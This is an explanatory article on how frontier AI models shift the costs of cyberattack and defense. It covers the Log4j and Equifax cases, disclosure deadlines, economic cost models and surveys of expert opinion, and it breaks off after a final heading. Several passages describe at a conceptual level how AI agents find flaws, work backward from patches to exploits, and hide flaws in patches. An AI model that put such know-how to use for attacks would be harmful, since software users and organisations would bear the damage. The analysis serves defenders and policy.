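# How frontier AI models change the costs of cyberattack and defense

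## How software flaws are found, exploited and fixed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or run their own commands on a company's server. Attackers look for vulnerabilities to exploit, while software makers and security teams look for the same ones to fix. For decades both sides relied on a small number of specialists, and the price of their time limited how many flaws anyone could find and use. Frontier AI models, the most capable systems from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, can now do a good part of that work. Security researchers and policymakers disagree about which side this helps more. Their dispute is about the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it.

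Understanding the dispute requires knowing what happens to a vulnerability between the day a programmer creates it and the day the last affected computer is safe. Log4j is a well-documented case from before AI played a part. It is a free component that programs written in Java use to log their own activity. A flaw in it caused a worldwide security emergency in December 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, later reconstructed the events almost day by day in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

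### Introduction and discovery

Vulnerabilities begin as ordinary programming mistakes. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and far fewer after thorough review. Not every bug is a vulnerability, and attackers cannot exploit every vulnerability, because the flawed code may give them no way to reach anything valuable.

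The flaw in Log4j came with a new feature. In July 2013, a member of the open-source community, the people who write and share free software, asked for a new way to look up stored data and supplied the code. The volunteers who maintain Log4j reviewed the code and accepted it on July 18. The feature also let outsiders run their own code on machines that used Log4j, and nobody reported this for more than eight years.

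The people who search for such flaws include software makers' own staff, outside researchers who collect rewards known as bug bounties, criminals, and firms that sell to governments. Before AI, they had two main methods. One was fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks. Setting up the tool took most of the time. Once running, it could find flaws in seconds, though mostly shallow ones. The other method was to read the code by hand, which took days, weeks or sometimes months but found deeper flaws. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they typically searched for about a month, and usually set the product aside if they had found nothing after two or three.

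A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about it. Zero-days are valuable because even an organization that installs every update is vulnerable to them, and before AI they could stay valuable for a long time. Ablon and Bogart estimated that after a private group found a vulnerability and built an attack on it, outsiders took an average of 6.9 years to find and disclose the same flaw. In a typical year, outsiders found only about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile.

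### Reporting and confirmation

On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit organization that supports Log4j. The email described the flaw, pointed to the faulty code and included a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that someone can trigger a vulnerability. A proof of concept may do no more than crash the program, whereas an exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. An exploit has to work reliably on machines its author does not control, and it often has to combine several vulnerabilities to get past a system's other protections.

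Whoever receives a report must then check whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, and how serious it is, a process security teams call triage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's program for finding flaws in important software, describes the steps for open-source code. Staff at Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists, and write a detailed report for the maintainers, who still have to design the fix. Each step needs someone who can understand unfamiliar code, and false reports take up that person's time too. Commercial software makers pay staff to do this work, but much open-source software, including components of expensive commercial products, depends on volunteers.

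### Disclosure deadlines

Publishing a flaw as soon as it is found gives attackers a head start, but if the finder tells only the software's maker, the maker may never fix it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic describes the industry's long-standing convention as publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch (an update that repairs the flaw) if the maker produces one sooner.

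Disclosure deadlines vary among those who find flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in both Google's and other companies' software, follows a *90+30 policy*. It gives the maker 90 days to release a patch, then gives users 30 days to install it before publishing the details. If the maker releases a patch on day 47, for example, Project Zero publishes on day 77. A maker that can't finish within 90 days but expects to do so within two more weeks may ask for a grace period. If there is no patch or grace period, the team publishes on day 90. When it has evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, it gives the maker seven days instead of 90.

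In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it also announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the affected product, its maker and the deadline. These announcements leave out the technical details. Project Zero said the trial would also cover reports from Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding bugs (Willis, 2025).

These rules bind only the people who choose to follow them, so an attacker who finds the same flaw on day 10 can use it that day. Secrecy can also fail for practical reasons. So many organizations used Log4j that Apache considered it impractical to keep the flaw secret while they all prepared.

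### What attackers learn from a fix

Apache's developers began reviewing a fix in a public code repository on November 29. They added it to the main code on December 5 and tagged a trial version the next day, without issuing a security warning. On December 9, a Chinese security company posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of an exploit on WeChat. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it was a reasonable hypothesis that the company, or someone connected to it, had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not verify this. Apache released the official fix on December 10, earlier than planned. For several days before that, anyone who knew where to look could read the fix, but users had no finished version to install.

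Most patches reveal something about the flaws they fix. An attacker can compare the code before and after a patch to see what changed, then work backward to the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, calls the patch "a roadmap to the bug." With open-source software, the attacker can read the change directly. With a closed product such as Microsoft Windows, the attacker has to compare compiled programs, which lack the names and structure that make source code readable. This comparison used to take an expert a lot of time.

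Once a software maker discloses or patches a vulnerability, the flaw is an N-day on every system that still lacks the patch. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on a given system. Part of this gap passes before users can install the fix. Xiao and colleagues studied 18 Firefox patches and found a median of 19 days between a fix and the release that included it, even though the browser updates itself and its makers work quickly.

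Before AI, working backward from a patch to an exploit was hard enough that defenders often had several weeks to install the patch. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-day vulnerabilities. *State of Exploit Development*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, matched about 11,000 published exploits to known vulnerabilities. The average exploit appeared 37 days after the patch, but 14 percent appeared before it and another 23 percent within a week after it.

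Analysts call this interval time to exploit and measure it in days from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. The number is negative when the attack comes first. The Log4j case shows how uncertain it can be. From December 1, eight days before public disclosure, one technology company saw activity that looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's proof of concept. The Board found no other confirmed use before December 9. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts per second.

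### The public catalogs

On the day it released the fix, Apache also published the flaw's entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. Each entry has a number that software makers, security tools and government notices can all use to identify the flaw. Many organizations, including Apache, are authorized to number the flaws in their own products. Government analysts gave the Log4j entry a severity score of 10, the maximum.

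The CVE catalog has limits as a warning system. Ablon and Bogart found that entries do not always describe a flaw's severity completely and accurately. Entries can also come late. Unit 42 found that 80 percent of the published exploits it examined appeared before the corresponding CVE entry.

A severity score also doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tracks this in a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. To add a flaw, CISA requires a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on what to do about it. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that created the list for federal agencies, gives the reason for it. Attackers had used less than 4 percent of known vulnerabilities, but they were exploiting 42 percent of those on the day of disclosure. A security team with limited hours was better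 off starting with the exploited flaws than working through every flaw with a high score. By early December 2026 the list had about 1,800 entries with repair deadlines, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

CISA replaced the 2021 order in June 2026. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reported that deadlines now depend on the risk each flaw presents. CISA (2026) named four factors: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. Agencies have three days to fix flaws with the most dangerous combination of these factors, and must also check whether someone has already broken in. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, called the three-day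 limit "extremely aggressive," since it assumes that a usable fix already exists. On Tuesday, October 27, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline of that Thursday for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

### Installation

Remediation is the work of removing the risk from a known flaw, which includes confirming the flaw, writing and installing a fix, and blocking access to the flaw in the meantime. A published fix protects a system only once it is installed, and the organizations that use the software have to install it. Their security teams must first find out where the flawed software runs. This was unusually hard with Log4j because developers had built it into thousands of other products and no list of its users existed. Installing an update can also interrupt a service that people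 depend on, so each organization has to weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of an attack.

After the first Log4j update, researchers examined the component more closely and found more flaws, and Apache issued further updates on three occasions before the end of December. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly what sixteen people work in a year. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, although it also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. Many of the reasons updates are installed late are unrelated to how hard a flaw is to find.

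### The price of expertise before AI

Outsiders rarely see the records of exploit developers, but Ablon and Bogart had access to those of a private group they call BUSBY. The records cover more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and for 159 of them show how long it took to turn a newly found vulnerability into a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, a tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days. Developers sometimes set a project aside for months. An exploit that ran well in the laboratory could still fail outside it.

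The two researchers used these figures to roughly estimate labor cost. They assumed a salary of $150,000 and added 40 percent for the employer's other costs, which comes to about $805 per working day. A month of searching and 22 days of building amount to about 37 working days, or just under $30,000 per exploit. The estimate leaves out equipment and searches that found nothing, so the true average was higher.

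Governments paid $50,000 to $100,000 for most of the exploits they bought, and up to $300,000 for some. Ablon and Bogart concluded that labor made up less than half of an exploit's cost and that scarcity explained most of the rest. Few people could do the work, and those who could were faster on systems they already knew because they could reuse pieces of earlier exploits. A newcomer who spent $30,000 would have got much less for it than an experienced developer.

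### How an AI agent does the same work

An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. Xiao and colleagues gave theirs a text editor and an isolated workspace on a Linux computer, with no internet access. For the Firefox tests, they also supplied the public code change and copies of the program from before and after the fix. In such a setup, the agent reads the code, picks a place where a mistake might lie, writes a test, runs it and uses the result to choose the next test. It continues until it reports success or uses up a fixed allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A separate program then checks the answer. In the Firefox tests, a proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old copy but not the new one. For larger searches, Anthropic describes a harness, the software around the model, that has the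 model map a whole body of code, start further agents on separate parts, sort their findings and draft reports.

AI companies charge for this work by the token, so the operator pays for each attempt whether or not it succeeds. An attempt at a difficult exploit may cost thousands of dollars. The operator can buy fifty attempts without recruiting anyone, but people still have to choose the target, prepare the workspace and judge the results, so salaries remain part of the total cost.

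The same scarce experts once found flaws, proved they were real, turned them into exploits, worked backward from patches to the underlying flaws, triaged reports and wrote fixes. Installing the fixes took a different and much larger group of people. The disagreement about AI and cybersecurity is over which of these steps have become cheap, and for whom.

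## How the costs of attack and defense are counted

When AI makes one step of an attack or a repair cheaper, the effect depends on how much of the total cost that step accounted for and who was paying it. Economists and security researchers have built fairly simple models to estimate this effect. The models leave out a great deal, and some of their results reverse when a single assumption changes.

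### The attacker's profit

A criminal group that attacks for money pays once for an exploit, which it either builds or buys. It then pays again for each organization it attacks, because someone has to find the target, break in, search the network and turn the access into cash. Its expected profit is:

profit = N(pv − c) − F

Here N is the number of targets, p is the chance that an attack succeeds, v is the value of a victim to the attacker, c is the cost per target, and F is the fixed cost of the exploit. The group pays c for every target but collects v only when an attack succeeds. The formula builds on Herley's condition in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that a criminal's average gain from an attack, counting failures, must exceed the average cost.

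Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even victim value, (c + F/N)/p. In an illustrative case with invented figures, a group attacks 400 targets and succeeds against half of them. The exploit costs $22,000, or $55 per target, and each target also takes $500 of skilled work, so each attempt costs $555. Because half the attempts fail, each success has to bring in at least $1,110. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit to $2,000 and the work on each target to $5, the break-even value falls to $20.

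| Illustrative case, 400 targets, half succeed | Exploit (F) | Cost per target (c) | Break-even victim value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $22,000 | $500 | $1,110 |
| Only the exploit gets cheaper | $2,000 | $500 | $1,010 |
| Only the work on each target gets cheaper | $22,000 | $5 | $120 |
| Both get cheaper | $2,000 | $5 | $20 |

Most of the drop comes from the cheaper work on each target, because that work made up $200,000 of the original $222,000 bill. For a group with only ten targets, the cost of the exploit matters more. A cheaper exploit alone lowers the group's break-even value from $5,400 to $1,400, while cheaper work on each target alone lowers it only to $4,410. Spies who want access to a few particular organizations therefore gain most from cheaper exploits, while criminals who attack hundreds gain most from cheaper work on each target.

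The starting figure for the exploit is close to the pre-AI labor cost of just under $30,000 that Ablon and Bogart's records imply. The $5 figure is more optimistic for the attacker. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a UK National Cyber Security Centre estimate of about £65 for one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. Using £65 instead of $5 would put the break-even value at a little under $200, still less than a fifth of its starting value.

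A group that already has the exploit should ignore what it paid for it and attack any further target for which pv is greater than c. In the example, the victim must be worth more than $1,000 before the change and more than $10 after it. Defenders can raise this break-even value by lowering p. If better security cuts the attacker's success rate from one in two to one in twenty, the break-even value rises tenfold, whatever the attacker's costs are.

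### Why most possible attacks never happened

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed despite taking few precautions. Security specialists often assume that a defense is only as strong as its weakest link, which is fair when a determined attacker has one victim in mind and will look for that link. Someone who attacks a million people at once has to make money on average across all of them. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. The paper concludes that many attacks are unprofitable overall, even where plenty of profitable victims exist.

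There are also too few attackers to target every user individually. Herley pointed out that the internet's two billion users at the time would have outnumbered even two million attackers by a thousand to one. An attacker can reach that many people only with what Herley calls a scalable attack, such as a spam email or a self-spreading program, which costs hardly more for two million people than for one million. Scalable attacks are also highly visible, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. A hands-on attack costs about as much for the hundredth victim as for the first. In another paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that hands-on attackers must make up for their small reach by choosing victims worth more than average, which they can do only if a victim's value is visible from outside.

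Attackers have difficulty choosing profitable targets, and an attempt on an unprofitable one costs them just as much. If one organization in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover costs, the attacker must find a visible sign, or combination of signs, that is about 500 times more common among the profitable organizations than among the rest.

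Attackers also have to turn access into money. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves with stolen passwords needed "money mules," people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible method. Each mule could be used only once or twice. Herley thought this explained why stolen credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. He mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, only as a possible strategy. Ransomware has since removed some of this difficulty, because victims pay the attacker directly.

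Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply this reasoning to "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In their account, many of these organizations escaped serious attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had more valuable targets. An attacker with time for only ten break-ins will choose the ten most valuable targets, so a small company worth $2,000 to an attacker may be safe even though that exceeds the break-even value of $1,110. Fear of arrest reduced the number of attacks further. Spending little on security was therefore risky but understandable for such companies. It becomes much riskier once a single attacker can run hundreds of attacks at a few dollars each.

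How quickly this happens depends on whether AI lowers all the costs in c or only some of them. A model that breaks into a network for $5 saves the attacker less if a person still has to spend a day negotiating the ransom.

### How much a defender should spend

Security is hard to budget for because its benefit is a loss that doesn't happen. The best-known method for setting a budget is a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. In the Gordon-Loeb model, a company loses L if someone breaches its data, and spending z on extra security lowers the chance of a breach to S(z). The company should choose the z that minimizes L × S(z) + z, its expected loss plus its spending. It should therefore keep spending until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

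*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) uses the example of a hypothetical appliance manufacturer. Losing one of its databases would cost $100 million, and the chance of a breach is 20 percent, so the expected loss is $20 million. The example assumes that each additional $1 million spent on security reduces the expected loss by less than the one before. The first million saves $10 million, the second $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million. A fifth million would save only about $670,000, so the company stops at $4 million, or 20 percent of the original expected loss.

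Gordon and Loeb found that, for two families of curves describing how spending reduces risk, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss. For the manufacturer's database, the limit would be about $7.4 million. They left open whether the limit held more generally, and *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved that it holds whenever the chance of a breach is log-convex in spending. Roughly, this means that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

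To prove the bound, let z be the amount the company spends and R the expected loss that remains when it stops spending. The last dollar saves one dollar, so it removes a share 1/R of the remaining loss. Under Lelarge's condition, every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so the original expected loss E was at least R × e^(z/R). It follows that z/E is at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which is never larger than 1/e.

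Lelarge expects the condition to hold because protections often work independently. If one measure stops half of attacks and another stops half of the rest, their effects multiply, and a sensible company buys the most effective measure per dollar first. But some risks do not follow this pattern. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives examples where the best amount to spend is close to 50 percent of the expected loss and, with slightly looser mathematical requirements, close to 100 percent. In these examples, a fixed sum removes the risk completely. If a company could eliminate an expected loss of $100,000 by replacing one old server for $90,000, and half measures would achieve little, it should replace the server.

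Even where the 37 percent limit holds, it is only the most a company should spend, and the best amount may be lower. The limit also assumes that the company cares only about its average loss, so a firm that a single breach would bankrupt may sensibly spend more. The best amount does not always rise with the chance of a breach. With the numbers in the manufacturer's example, a company should spend $4 million to protect a $100 million database with a 60 percent chance of a breach, but $3 million if the chance is 80 percent, because the example assumes that spending reduces the risk faster where security is worst.

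### When the attacker responds

Gordon and Loeb assume that a company's security spending doesn't affect its chance of being attacked. But a profit-seeking criminal will go elsewhere if an attack stops paying. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) therefore adds an attacker who sees how well the company has protected itself and then decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c, and a success brings a gain G. The attacker makes no attempts if the chance that a single attempt succeeds is 1 − e^(−c/G) or lower. This threshold is close to c/G when c is small compared with G.

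As attempts get cheaper, defenders have to stop a larger share of them to deter an attacker. If an attempt costs $500 and success is worth $50,000, the defender has to hold the chance of success to about 1 percent per attempt. If the attempt costs $5, the defender has to hold it to about 0.01 percent. Alternatively, the defender can reduce the attacker's gain, for example by keeping a smaller amount of valuable data.

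Ebel and Mitra also found that attackers make the most attempts against moderately secure systems. In one of their examples, where an attempt costs a tenth of the gain, the attacker makes no attempts if each has less than about a 10 percent chance of success, and makes the most when the chance is about 24 percent. Weaker systems take fewer attempts to breach. The optimal amount for the defender to spend is generally well above the amount calculated with Gordon and Loeb's model, and it can jump after a small change in the system's initial vulnerability.

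The model assumes that attempts are independent, which favors a persistent attacker. But if an exploit fails because the target has installed the patch, running it another hundred times won't help. The hundredfold figure above is best read as the worst case, in which each cheap attempt uses a new approach.

### Who pays and who benefits

In these models, the defender has one budget and one set of losses. With software, several parties share the work and the losses. The maker, or in many open-source projects a group of unpaid volunteers, does the work of fixing flaws, while each organization that uses the software bears the cost and risk of installing the fix. If an organization doesn't install it, its customers or other organizations connected to it bear part of any loss.

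The 2017 breach of the US credit reporting company Equifax shows that the people who bear the costs of defense can be different from those who benefit. Equifax used Apache Struts, a free component for building web applications. Murphy and Stone recount that Apache announced a serious flaw in Struts in March, and that Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in on May 13, and the company took 76 days to notice. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans. Apache's developers had already done the work of fixing the flaw and gained nothing when anyone installed the fix. Equifax would have had to pay for a reliable inventory of its software, which its own auditors had recommended years earlier. Much of the benefit would have gone to the people whose records were stolen, who had no say in the matter. Equifax later paid at least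 $380 million to compensate them, or about $2.60 each.

Companies are rarely liable for all the harm their breaches cause to others, so it can be rational for them to ignore part of it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that counts these outside losses. If a breach carries an expected loss of $1 million for the company and $3 million for everyone else, the ceiling on security spending is about $370,000 based on the company's loss alone and about $1.5 million based on the total loss. A company that spends sensibly given its own losses may therefore spend far less than society needs it to.

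When companies' computers are connected, a company that secures its own machines also makes them less likely to infect others'. Lelarge showed that such companies always spend less on security than would be best for the group. In some cases, a company's own incentive to spend weakens as more of the others protect themselves, while in others it strengthens, but then every company may wait for another to start.

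A saving for one party can raise another's costs. If AI helps a software maker fix three times as many flaws, the maker's cost per fix falls, but its customers may have three times as many fixes to install. Those who pay for the installation share in the maker's savings only if the maker passes them on, perhaps as automatic updates or cheaper support.

### A balance between particular adversaries

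People discussing AI often ask whether offense or defense has the advantage. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argued that this question has no answer for cyberspace as a whole. Slayton's measure compares the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of the defense to the defender, minus its cost. All four quantities depend on who is attacking whom and why.

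Slayton tested this on Stuxnet, a famous offensive operation in which the United States and Israel used a program to sabotage machinery at an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, a longer article on the subject, Slayton concluded that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it set back the nuclear program by less than three months. The attackers also had to learn exactly how the plant's centrifuges worked, which was harder than breaking into the computers. Engineers tend to pass on such knowledge in person without storing it on a computer, so the attackers had to rely on traditional spying, which was expensive and risky.

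The attack may still have been worth its higher cost. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at far more than either spent, so a determined attacker might reasonably pay such a price again. An attack can also cause large losses but earn the attacker little. The WannaCry attack of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Defenders base their decisions on the losses and attackers base theirs on the ransom, so the damage an attack could do is a poor guide to whether a criminal would attempt it. The motive for WannaCry, which the US government attributed to North Korea, is still unclear.

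The balance also depends on skill. Slayton acknowledges that complex software favors attackers, since defenders are unlikely to find every flaw first. But a defender has full access to its own systems and can keep scanning and updating them. Slayton blames most failures of defense on poor management. On this view, a cheap tool for finding flaws changes the balance differently for a company that installs updates overnight than for one that doesn't know what software it runs.

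*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense. Slayton's definition may help explain why both lists are so long, since two claims that seem to contradict each other may each be true of a different adversary.

### When both sides spend more

AI could make attackers and defenders better at finding flaws by about the same factor. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that this would usually still shift the balance between them. In their models, growth on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

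In one simple model of zero-days, a piece of software contains K flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws it has found that the defender has missed. On average, there are A × (K − D)/K such flaws, as long as neither side's effort exceeds what it takes to find all K.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort. If each finds 10, the attacker ends up with an average of 9 usable flaws, because the defender has found few of the same ones. The attacker's average peaks at 25, when each side finds 50. It falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. Increasing effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender is still missing many flaws, and helps the defender later, when few are left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the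 same pattern in land warfare, where an invader can concentrate at one weak point if the front is thinly manned but not if it is fully manned.

Before AI, software was probably near the low end of this curve. Ablon and Bogart found a low yearly rediscovery rate, which is consistent with little overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. If so, more searching by both sides would help attackers for a while. But Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because automated tools may tend to find the same flaws. In their model, more overlap favors the defender, even at low levels of effort.

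The result depends on both sides finding more flaws. If the attacker goes from 10 flaws to 100 while the defender stays at 10, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 9 to 90, and the advantage never shifts to the defender. Murphy and Stone raise this objection about trailing-edge organizations, which may not spend more until after a serious attack. The model also treats everyone with an interest in fixing the software as a single defender, so it ignores how costs are divided between makers and users.

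Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together produce the pattern. First, full defensive coverage of a weak point must make attacks there fail. Second, the defender must be able to fully cover every weak point. Third, at lower levels of investment, some gaps must remain that the attacker can use. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every weak point. They argue that missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its missile, then on average 20 of 100 missiles get past 100 interceptors, and 40 of 200 get past 200. More interceptors per missile would help, but matching the attacker one for one never gives full coverage, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

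Software could fail the same condition if programmers add flaws faster than defenders remove them. The zero-day model assumes that no new flaws appear during the period it covers. For attacks on AI systems, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that defenders will eventually close a fixed, finite set of weaknesses if every remaining weakness has some minimum chance of discovery in each round of testing, and if repairs work and last. If the set keeps growing, defenders may eventually close each weakness and still face an open one at every moment.

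The full-coverage condition also holds less reliably for software than the model suggests. In the model, an attacker can no longer use a flaw once the defender finds it. Equifax knew about the flaw, had the fix and had installed it almost everywhere, but attackers still used the flaw. An organization in that position gains little when defenders elsewhere find more flaws, and may even be worse off, since each published fix gives attackers another flaw to study.

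## The case that attackers gain more

Many security researchers expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least for the next few years. Potter, Guo and colleagues, from the University of California and Google, make this case in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), a review of 183 papers and other reports published up to August 2025. They found that attackers were already using AI widely, while defenders had hardly begun to use it for writing or installing fixes.

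They also asked experts to rate the future balance from 0, where only attackers benefit from AI, to 100, where only defenders do. The average answer was 34 for two years ahead, 44 for five years and 50, or parity, for ten. These averages are only a rough guide to expert opinion, because just 34 people finished the survey, the researchers recruited them through colleagues, and about 29 percent expected defenders to be ahead within two years. But the near-term view has persisted since stronger models arrived. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also predicts that attackers will benefit first, with a possible shift toward defenders later.

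Part of the argument is that attackers and defenders use the same skills. A model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and an agent that installs patches across a network could install malicious software the same way. Potter and colleagues call these overlaps equivalence classes, which on their own show only that both sides gain. The researchers base their conclusion that attackers gain more on four differences between the sides: attackers lose little when an attempt fails, defenders have to keep their systems running, fixes cost more and take longer than attacks, and attackers need only one attack to work.

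### Attackers can afford to fail

An attacker whose AI tool fails can usually adjust it and try again, but a defender's mistakes do more harm. A detection system that misses an intrusion may let the attacker in, and one that raises false alarms interrupts legitimate work. Potter and colleagues therefore expect attackers to adopt AI tools while the tools are still unreliable, and defenders to wait or pay people to check the results.

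Tests from 2025 show how much repeated attempts can help. In CyberGym, a benchmark of more than 1,500 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, an agent tries to write a proof of concept for each one. Song, one of Potter's co-authors, reported in the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 28 percent with one attempt each and about 67 percent with thirty. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, thirty would have solved nearly all of them, so some tasks were evidently too hard for the model however often it tried.

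Defenders looking for flaws can retry as easily as attackers can, because a program can check the answer and a failed attempt harms nobody. The attacker's tolerance for failure matters more where defenders have no quick check, such as when they must decide whether an employee's odd behavior is a break-in. It should matter less as models improve, because a tool that works one time in ten is useful only to someone who can tolerate nine failures, while both sides can use one that nearly always works.

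### Defenders have to keep systems running

Potter and colleagues argue that defenders need reliability most, while attackers mainly want scale, because an attack that fails on one system may succeed on another. A hospital, for example, can't switch off its records system whenever an AI tool suspects an attack. Defenders also find AI tools hard to trust because they often can't tell why a tool has flagged a program or predict when it will be wrong.

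This difference still existed in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools slows their adoption in critical sectors but doesn't hold attackers back. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski still described the tools as unreliable, hard to validate and hard to use safely in live systems. The National Academies add that checking alerts and installing patches are hard to speed up because several teams have to coordinate.

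AI also gives defenders more to check. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a model can produce a plausible but false vulnerability report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. The paper also cites research on attacks that hide new flaws in apparently helpful patches. These attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defenses caught only around 62 percent of them.

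### Fixes take longer than attacks

Even when a patch works, organizations have to test it, resolve conflicts with their other software, install it everywhere and confirm that nothing broke. Potter and colleagues point out that attackers can use this delay to build exploits from the patch, and that some old systems never receive a fix. Song cited an estimate that hospitals take an average of 471 days to install a patch.

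The part of this premise about software makers has weakened since 2025. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied large US technology firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public. Compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

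Much of that fall comes from the rise in disclosures. Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited, and if disclosures more than double while that number stays the same, the share exploited falls by more than half. Attackers apparently gained nothing from the extra disclosures, which counts against the idea that finding more flaws mainly helps them, but they didn't exploit fewer flaws than before either. The firms also had a head start that most defenders lack, and how fast they wrote fixes doesn't show how quickly their customers installed them.

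### Skilled attackers become less scarce

Many defenses also depend on skilled attackers being scarce. Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI models, calls this assumption attacker scarcity in *Offense at Scale*. Like Murphy and Stone, Irregular thinks this scarcity has protected poorly defended organizations, such as a 50-person software company. It thinks large enterprises rely on it too, because their security teams plan for a limited number of serious attempts and expect many attackers to get stuck for lack of expertise.

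Irregular argues that AI can undermine these plans even if a person still directs the attack, because a model can do the steps that used to require a rare specialist. It expects defenders' daily operations to fail first, as alerts arrive faster than analysts can investigate them. Any steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as negotiating a ransom, will still limit the number of attacks.

Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) argue in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that an agent can be useful without outperforming human hackers if it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. These terms refer roughly to how fast it works, how many targets it can attack, how many kinds of task it can do, and how difficult those tasks can be. A mediocre agent could therefore do great harm by attacking ten thousand companies at once.

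But a mediocre agent could also help defenders by checking ten thousand computers for missing updates. AI can therefore matter to both sides before it matches the best experts. Schneier has since taken a more balanced view. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) reject the idea that either side has a permanent advantage. They think defense will probably win eventually, perhaps after a few years of constant hacks.

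### Faster experts and capable beginners

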